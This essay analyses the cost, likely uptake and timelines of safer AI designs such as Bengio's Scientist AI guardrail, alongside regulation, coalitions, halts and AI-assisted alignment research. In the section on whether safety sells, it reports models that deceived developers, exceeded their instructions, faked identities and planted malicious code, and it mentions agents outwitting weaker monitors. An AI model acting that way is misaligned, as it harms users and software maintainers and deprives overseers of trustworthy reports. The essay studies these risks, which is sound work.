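A safer design would reduce the danger only if the leading companies adopted it, or if someone else used it to build something as useful. Both depend on the alignment tax, which for a new design includes the computing power to train and run it, lost capability, and the time of skilled staff. Most of the publicly available figures are for Scientist AI, because Bengio discussed its alignment tax in an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026.

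### Computing power and money

Bengio doesn't expect a Scientist AI to cost much more to train than an ordinary model of the same size, since it would use the same kinds of network and nearly the same data. But a company that kept its existing model and added a full-size Scientist AI to monitor it would have to train both, and Bengio agreed with Wiblin that this would take roughly twice the computing power. He expects a full-scale Scientist AI trained from scratch to cost billions of dollars.

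A smaller monitor would be cheaper. Bengio thinks a guardrail might need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm, but he warns that an agent could outwit a monitor less intelligent than itself. Nobody knows how small a monitor could be before an agent could outwit it.

The doubling also covers only training. Bengio's guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, so every action requires at least two estimates. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens per action, and a guardrail of the same size uses five 200-token explanations for each estimate. The check then adds 2,000 tokens and triples the running cost. If a small model screened every action first and sent only 5% to the full check, that check would add 10% to the running cost on average, but any harm the small model missed would get through.

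The leading companies could afford all this. Wiblin put their combined spending at hundreds of billions of dollars. If they spent $300 billion, a $3 billion model would be 1% of the total. LawZero had raised only about $35 million from philanthropy by April 2026. Its backers include the Gates Foundation and the Future of Life Institute (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*).

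In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing power in Canada, as Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero's announcement (2026) says "up to" that amount. If a full-scale model cost US$2 billion, the whole sum would pay for about a tenth of it. Bengio thinks hundreds of millions are enough for a proof of concept, which could persuade companies to pay for the rest. In October he wrote that LawZero had a plan to secure "billions more" (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026).

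### Would it be less capable?

Bengio says his proposed safer design, Scientist AI, wouldn't be less capable than today's frontier systems and might be more capable. One of his reasons is that its reasoning has to be logically coherent, like the steps of a proof.

That could well help with questions of fact, but it may help less with carrying out tasks. Wiblin pointed out that a year or two earlier, models knew an enormous amount but still struggled to navigate a web page, and needed a lot of extra training to become useful agents. Bengio answered that Scientist AI could learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. However, many of those records would come from agents trained in the usual way, and his group warned in its July paper against training the Predictor on the results of its own actions. Scientist AI might therefore lag behind the agents it learned from.

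The guardrail could also make an agent less useful by blocking harmless actions. If it wrongly blocks 1% of them, an agent has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task without interruption. The agent could often find another way or ask a person, but longer tasks would be interrupted more often, and companies most want to use agents for long tasks.

Wiblin asked Bengio why companies hadn't already adopted such a method. Bengio said that the mathematics hadn't been published, though it since has been, and that competition leaves companies with money to spare but not attention. Wiblin suggested that a leading company that moved 20% of its staff to a new method would fall behind if the method failed, while a company already losing might be more willing to gamble, though neither he nor Bengio named a likely candidate.

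The companies' lack of interest is only weak evidence against the idea, because LawZero has not published results from a trained Scientist AI for them to judge. Its planned comparison of small models would provide better evidence. If the Scientist AI models did as well as ordinary ones and companies still ignored them, Bengio's explanation would be much more plausible.

### Where skilled people should work

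Many safety researchers would rather fix current models. Wiblin illustrated their reasoning with rough numbers. If fixing the worst problems would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, a much better design could then remove only the last 10 percentage points.

Bengio replied that people can do both, and that developing an alternative would cost a fraction of what companies spend now. Wiblin's numbers also describe the value of all the repair work together, not the value of one more person doing it. Irving told Reed in June that safety researchers at AI companies face diminishing returns, and that many would do more good in governments or non-profits, though he wouldn't want all of them to leave at once. Bengio went further in October and urged those who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. One more researcher probably adds more to a design that few people are working on,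 provided it has a reasonable chance of working.

### How much delay a company can afford

An expense that is trivial for one company can ruin another. Irving suggested that companies close to training a very dangerous model could pause for at least a few months and move resources from capabilities to safety. During such a pause, he said, they might be able to use algorithms that are 2 to 10 times slower.

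Some simple arithmetic shows why a pause matters so much. Suppose that ability depends only on effective computing power, which combines the number of chips with how efficiently the software uses them. If every company's effective computing power grows by a factor of g each year, a design that needs c times as much puts its user behind by

delay in years = ln c / ln g

The table assumes that g is 4, which is an invented figure.

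| Computing power needed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 6 months |
| 10 times as much | 20 months |
| 100 times as much | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times as much | 5 years |

A company six months ahead of its rivals could just about afford to double its costs. A company level with its rivals would fall behind unless it could buy twice as many chips. The last two rows show roughly the penalty for using OpenAI's readable sparse networks, and no company in a race would accept a penalty that large.

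If all the companies paused together, none would fall behind the others by using a slower method. But a short pause would help only with the designs that need less extra computing. A training run that normally takes one month would take ten months with an algorithm ten times slower, unless the company freed up chips by stopping other work.

Irving thinks slowing AI down would hardly hurt the economy, because people have only begun to learn what existing models can do. He also thinks that fewer than ten people, including company chiefs and national leaders, could slow it down if they agreed to. But he says the company chiefs don't want to hear this, and will consider slowing down only if others do too.

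### Does safety sell?

Companies sometimes give up a capable model because it isn't safe enough. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But in tests it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions.

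If unsafe models can't be sold, a design that avoids the problem is worth money. Bengio expects the first customers to be in fields such as banking and defence, where one bad action can be disastrous. Suppose an agent saves a bank $1,000 per task but has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $5,000 per task, so the bank would lose money by using it. An agent that saved only $800 per task but had a one in a million chance of causing the same loss would be worth using, because its expected loss would be $50.

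Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but doubts that companies will keep making such choices. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Anthropic might take advantage of the delay, and Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which were further behind, had a strong incentive to ignore safety concerns and catch up. OpenAI's bar for releasing models wasn't especially high either, since it had already released GPT-6 Astra, which in AISI's simulations created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects.

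The cancellation is also poor evidence of demand for a new design. OpenAI said it would keep the same base model and work on its faults. By December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's test. As long as a company can repair a model within a few months, it has little commercial reason to replace the whole method.

Customers will pay to avoid their own losses. The bank's calculation leaves out harm to other people, who would suffer nearly all the harm in a catastrophe. Competition alone will therefore produce some safety, but probably less than Bengio wants.

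### Adding a guardrail to existing models

LawZero's easiest route is to sell or give companies a guardrail for the agents they already have. Bengio thinks companies are much more likely to accept an add-on than a new way of training, because an add-on would disrupt their work less. LawZero could make an early version of the guardrail cheaply by further training an existing open model, but Bengio's mathematical guarantee would not apply to that version.

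The company would still control the guardrail. If the guardrail blocked too many useful actions, the company could raise the threshold for blocking or switch it off for important customers. Bengio says society should decide how much risk is acceptable, but in a voluntary arrangement the company would decide. The guardrail also leaves the original agent in place, with any unwanted goals it has.

### A coalition of governments

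Bengio would prefer a group of countries to develop advanced AI together. They would agree to do it safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. Wiblin thought that countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia had little hope of beating the leading companies by using the same methods, but might have a chance with a method those companies weren't pursuing. Bengio added that a safer technology would give such countries something to bargain with.

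A coalition would need at least ten times the money from Canada and Germany to build a full-scale model, and more to keep up with later ones. Its members would also have to trust one another. Wiblin worried that they might use the AI to oppress other countries or their own people, or that one member might take control. Bengio would start with democracies and have them agree on ways to check that every member follows the rules, but he acknowledges that these checks need more research.

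Agreement could also take too long. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme stopped counting on a timely international deal to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. Even if a coalition built a safe AI, that alone would not stop others from building a dangerous one.

### A legal requirement

A law could impose the same safety burden on every company, so none would lose out by being careful. Senator Adam Schiff makes this case in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) and says the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation". In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow.

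*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

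The strongest proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability would make developers pay for some of the harm that the bank's calculation leaves out, though no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

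None of the three is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Companies that ask for regulation may also want a weak version. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a leaked draft from Anthropic was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that, after similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

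These bills mostly address how dangerous a model is rather than how its developers trained it. They would help a new design only if regulators demanded stronger evidence of safety than companies could produce for current models. Regulators may hesitate to demand this while no alternative exists, since they would in effect be banning frontier AI. Bengio thinks a working example of a safe and competitive model would make strict rules much easier to pass. LawZero's public funding could pay for a small example before any law or customer requires it.

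## How long would the work take?

Estimates of how long it would take to make AI substantially safer range from about a year to more than 300 years, in large part because people are estimating different things. Some estimate the time to a prototype, such as a small model that shows a method works. Others estimate the time to a competitive system, one good enough for companies to use in place of their current ones. The longest estimates are for a method that people could trust with a superintelligence, whose work they may be unable to check.

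### Prototypes and competitive systems

Bengio, one of the optimists, told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that his path to safe AI was "not something that's going to take a decade". He gave this estimate because Scientist AI would reuse most of what companies already have, and its training objective is close to that of pretraining, which he thinks works better than reinforcement learning. He said the speed depended mostly on getting the resources for training, although LawZero still had to test the new objective. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products, guardrails for other companies' agents, in 2027.

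To get from a guardrail to a competitive system, LawZero would have to show that its small models are as capable as ordinary ones, find someone to pay billions of dollars for a full-scale model, train it, and build an agent on top of it. Nobody has yet proved that such an agent would be safe. These steps mostly have to happen in order. A decade could be enough, but the 2027 date is only for the guardrail.

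The UK's Safeguarded AI programme also ends in late 2027. Dalrymple's 2024 plan allowed about four years to get from a new modelling language to a gatekeeper that a real organisation would use. Since the programme changed course, that deadline has applied mainly to software tools.

### Methods for superintelligence

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, promised a new team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one and have many copies do most of the work. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The team lasted only ten months, so its end is poor evidence about whether four years would have been enough, though it does suggest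 that a company's priorities can change long before a research deadline.

John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, has the most useful record of estimates because he publishes an update nearly every year. In *The Plan* (2021), he gave himself and the rest of the field a better than even chance of learning to align AI before human-level AI arrived, which he expected in 10 to 15 years. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he disclosed that his private estimate was eight years, with about three for the core theory and five for making it work in practice. He also expected alignment research to settle on shared questions and tools, as a mature science does, by about 2026.

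Those five years have now passed. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), Wentworth wrote that he had largely given up hope of that change and put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and David Lorell had spent three or four months trying to turn their theory into an image editor that could, for example, move one person's head. The editor didn't work well, and they learned little from the failure. They thought they needed to be three or four times as productive to be roughly on track. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), they were still looking for their next major result. One reader objected that they were trying to find a general theory of abstraction from too few examples.

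RESI, the institute founded by cryptographers, gives no figure for how long the work would take. Its founders write that their approach "has to be" fast enough.

 

The founders point out that a field can move quickly once the right people agree on the right questions, and that partial results can improve current systems along the way. The history of cryptography partly supports this. Public-key encryption appeared in 1976, a rigorous definition of secure encryption in 1982, and zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. But Canetti's universal composability, the kind of result RESI wants for AI, didn't appear until 2001.

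Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic. By 2024 he no longer believed that civilisation as it stands would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions can't tell real progress from bogus progress. He thinks people would first have to enhance human intelligence. He and Nate Soares write in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a supplement to their book, that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough, but that 300 years without them would not.

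People who want governments to delay superintelligence also have to estimate how long the delay should last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a MIRI proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, suggests "potentially decades". In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment.

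| Who and when | What would be finished | How long | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero, 2026 | First guardrail products | During 2027 | Its own plans |
| Bengio, 2026 | Scientist AI | Less than a decade | It reuses current methods |
| Dalrymple, 2024 | First real use of a gatekeeper | About 4 years | A funded programme |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Core problems of aligning superintelligence | 4 years | AI would do most of the research |
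| Wentworth, 2022 | A theory of agents that works in practice | 8 years from 2021 | His own rate of progress |
| RESI, 2026 | Foundations for safe superintelligence | No figure | Cryptography, and help from AI |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Alignment of superintelligence | About a decade, ending in 2040 | A scenario with a verified slowdown |
| Scher and colleagues, 2026 | Alignment of superintelligence | Potentially decades | The research is at an early stage |
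| Yudkowsky, by 2024 | Alignment of superintelligence | More than 30–50 years | Institutions can't recognise real progress |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Alignment of superintelligence | About 100 years with retries, over 300 without | Nobody would survive a serious mistake |

Several of these estimates could be right at once. LawZero could sell a useful guardrail in 2027 even if nobody learned to align a superintelligence for another 50 years. But Bengio and Yudkowsky do disagree, because Bengio expects his mathematical argument to hold for a superintelligent predictor too.

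Someone can be confident that alignment has a solution without knowing when it will be found. In March 2026, Geoffrey Irving told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he was fairly optimistic that a solution exists, and that someone would find it in "50 years, 100 years, thousand years".

### Learning from mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares base their figures on the history of astronomy. For more than a thousand years, most astronomers agreed that the Sun went round the Earth. Galileo then saw through his telescope that moons were circling Jupiter, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that everything circled the Earth. Scientists often agree on a wrong answer first and correct it when the evidence becomes overwhelming. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with superintelligence, the overwhelming evidence would be an AI that kills everyone.

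The chance to retry matters more than extra years. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each serious attempt at alignment has a 30% chance of working, and researchers can see when one has failed and try something else. The chance that at least one of five attempts works is then 83%. If the first failure is fatal, the chance stays at 30%, and extra years help only if they improve the first attempt.

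However, Galileo corrected the astronomers with a better instrument, without anybody having to die. Alignment researchers are trying to build instruments too, such as methods for reading a network and small experiments that reproduce a difficulty expected in superintelligence. A proof checker also finds mistakes without anybody running a dangerous system. But Galileo could observe Jupiter's moons because they already existed, whereas superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so researchers can test their instruments only on weaker AIs. They might get many safe retries on some parts of the problem but none on the step to superintelligence.

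Wentworth thinks even safe retries can be wasted, because alignment researchers don't yet know which measurements would show progress. Engineers who keep improving a glider's range, for example, will not reach the moon. He still values experiments as a way to test theory, much as engineers test single beams and columns before building a skyscraper.

Yudkowsky and people such as Leike, who expect to repair models step by step, have different timetables in large part because they disagree about whether people would survive their mistakes.

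### Work that more people cannot speed up

Money and staff shorten some kinds of research much more than others. Soares's *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with a deliberately simple model. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of them into separate five-year projects, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems, each needing 25 years of work that must be done in sequence. Researchers can work on all four problems at once, but the research would still take at least 25 years, however many people joined.

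The whole project therefore takes at least 25 years, however many people join. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings human-level AI two years closer would leave too little time, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of the work that can be divided among people.

The numbers are invented, but there are real examples of this kind of work. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats two of Soares's, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity, and eight people of his ability working together would probably not have done it in one year.

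Soares also thinks that alignment researchers rarely build on one another's progress. Skilled newcomers tend to start a new line of research instead of helping to finish an existing one. This is less of a drawback if nobody knows which line will succeed. If twenty lines are pursued in parallel, and each takes ten years and has an independent 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one works, though finding out still takes ten years. Resolution's plan to pursue several theories at once is a bet of this kind.

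This also helps explain why Bengio talks about resources and Wentworth about understanding. Bengio believes that he has the main idea, so what remains is largely engineering, which money can speed up. Wentworth is still looking for ideas. Estimates for such work are less reliable, and may be too long or too short, because a field can seem stuck for years until someone finds a better way to frame the problem. Soares doesn't consider alignment extraordinarily hard as a technical problem, but he worries that almost nobody is working on the hard parts.

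### The speed of AI-assisted mathematics

Until recently, mathematics was a standard example of work that nobody could hurry. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 problems mathematicians and AI had resolved. They had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. The six-month pace was about 70 times the 1992–2025 average.

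djbinder found no evidence that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can take more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

This seriously challenges the view that deep theory has to take decades. Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve some of these problems, and many people would have said the missing work had to be done one step after another. An AI can try many approaches at once, doesn't need years of training for each subject, and can use a proof checker to test whether it has succeeded.

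Unlike problems like the Riemann hypothesis, much of alignment theory has no agreed statement to prove. The mathematician David Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Alignment researchers need that understanding before they can know which theorems would make an AI safe.

The speed-up should therefore help some programmes sooner than others. ARC's claim that its methods can always match sampling is nearly precise enough for an AI to try to prove or refute. Wentworth's search for his next major result is much further from that point. If AI settles several precise conjectures in alignment theory over the next year but the definitions remain as vague as before, that would show that finding the right questions was the slow part.

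### The part that stays slow

A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much a partial speed-up helps. If a project would take T years without AI, and AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

years needed = T × (1 − p) + T × p / s

If AI made 90% of a 30-year project 20 times faster, the project would take about 4.4 years, because 27 years of work would shrink to 1.35 and the other three would stay the same. If AI sped up only half of the work equally, the project would take about 15.8 years.

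| Share of the work AI speeds up | Years needed if AI is 20 times faster | Years needed if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.8 | 15 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 3 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 98% | 2.1 | 0.6 |

Once AI is fast, widening the range of work it can do helps much more than making it even faster. An AI that can do half the work instantly would save less time than a fast one that can do 90% of it.

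Google DeepMind's experience fits this pattern. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure can't go directly into the formula, because a change that needs a minute of someone's attention counts the same as one that needs a day. But it shows that a company can automate most of its code-writing and still have to wait for people, experiments and computing power. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, so the October finding may already be going out of date.

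Theoretical work could speed up more than AI development, because a proof needs no large training run. Irving, who is counting on this, told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a checker can give a model feedback on whether its proof is correct. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI as well as on people.

### Can AI do alignment research?

How much alignment research AI can safely take over depends largely on how well people can judge the results. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks there is "a real shot" at automating this research safely, but many ways to fail (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, 2025). He is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He suggests having AI do a huge amount of that first, then using the results to help automate the conceptual work, where people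 have to rely more on judgement.

Some of the work whose results can be checked has already begun. Anthropic's AI agents found a remedy for deception that worked better than ideas from experienced researchers, which was possible because each experiment returned a score. There is no comparable score for a question such as "would this training method still work on a superintelligence?"

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could be disastrous even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. In the plan they criticise, AI agents build the case that each new generation of agents is safe, and take over the research once they outperform people at all of it. The agents have to do many tasks that people can't judge reliably, so they could produce a safety case that is convincing but wrong, and a company might release a misaligned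 superintelligence because of it.

Wentworth similarly worries that researchers' own understanding will limit how much AI can help, because they will have to tell real progress from plausible "slop". He still expects them to hand some of the work to AI if superintelligence comes soon. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes could make people complacent just before the work becomes too hard for them to check.

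AI may also speed up work on dangerous systems more easily than work on safety. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that companies can measure capabilities progress by revenue and try again after a failure, whereas people have to judge alignment for themselves and might not survive a mistake. If AI made both kinds of research ten times faster, the time alignment needs and the time available for it would both shrink to a tenth.

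Carlsmith's order of work seems the most sensible response, since it begins where errors are easiest to catch. But it doesn't guarantee that the checkable research will make the rest checkable. If 90% of a 30-year programme is checkable, the remaining 10% would still take people three years, during which they would be deciding whether to trust everything else.

### How much time is there?

In the interview Reed recorded in June 2026, Irving said superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years. He thinks the main uncertainty is whether models will become good at tasks without a clear score, such as planning and judgement. He expects them to, because companies keep collecting data on such tasks and models are getting better at turning poor data into useful training. He accepts that superintelligence could take ten years and hopes it will take longer. In *Sequent*, which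 announced Resolution under its former name, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues said that superintelligence might come in the next few years and that it was unclear whether alignment would be ready.

Other forecasts allow somewhat more time. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. At the end of 2024, Wentworth thought that AI able to improve itself was two to three years away if the reasoning models of the time turned out to be as important as people claimed, and about ten years away if they didn't.

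If Irving is right, LawZero's first guardrails should be ready in time, and a larger model might be too if someone funds it soon. A 30-year research programme could finish within three years only if AI made about 95% of the work 20 times faster. Finishing in two years would require the same speedup on about 98% of the work. Nobody has shown that AI can do anything close to that share of alignment research.

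Wentworth wrote in 2021 that he would change strategy once human-level AI was 18 to 24 months away, and spend the remaining time assembling the best method he could from whatever people then understood. Applying his rule to Irving's forecast for superintelligence puts that change between June 2026 and the end of 2027. With ten years left, however, there might be time for Bengio's whole plan and, with AI's help, a good deal of theory.

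### Preparing for a halt

People can also try to gain time by slowing AI progress. Irving told Reed that the right moment to slow down was "now", or some time in the past. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress.

MIRI wants governments to prepare much longer restrictions. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover a model like DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, powerful AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because better algorithms can make up for less computing power,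 the coalition would also ban some AI research. People could keep using existing models.

Nearly every country would need to join the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a deal between only those two countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will, and that a halt would give up real benefits and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They want a draft agreement ready in case leaders change their minds, because a halt will become harder to enforce as chips spread and algorithms improve.

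That is a good argument for preparing, whether or not one shares MIRI's pessimism. Little is lost if a plan goes unused, while negotiating one from nothing could take longer than the two or three years that Irving expects. The case for a halt of several decades is weaker, because it depends on what people would do with the time. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own reasoning, even 300 years would not be enough without some safe way to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky proposes enhancing human intelligence, but embryo selection would take at least a generation to produce adult researchers, and nobody has yet shown that gene editing can make people more intelligent.

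The limits would also affect work on safer designs. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. With the coalition's approval, LawZero could therefore train the small models it plans to compare. Training a full-scale Scientist AI costing billions of dollars would far exceed the limit, so the coalition would have to decide how much evidence it wanted before making an exception.
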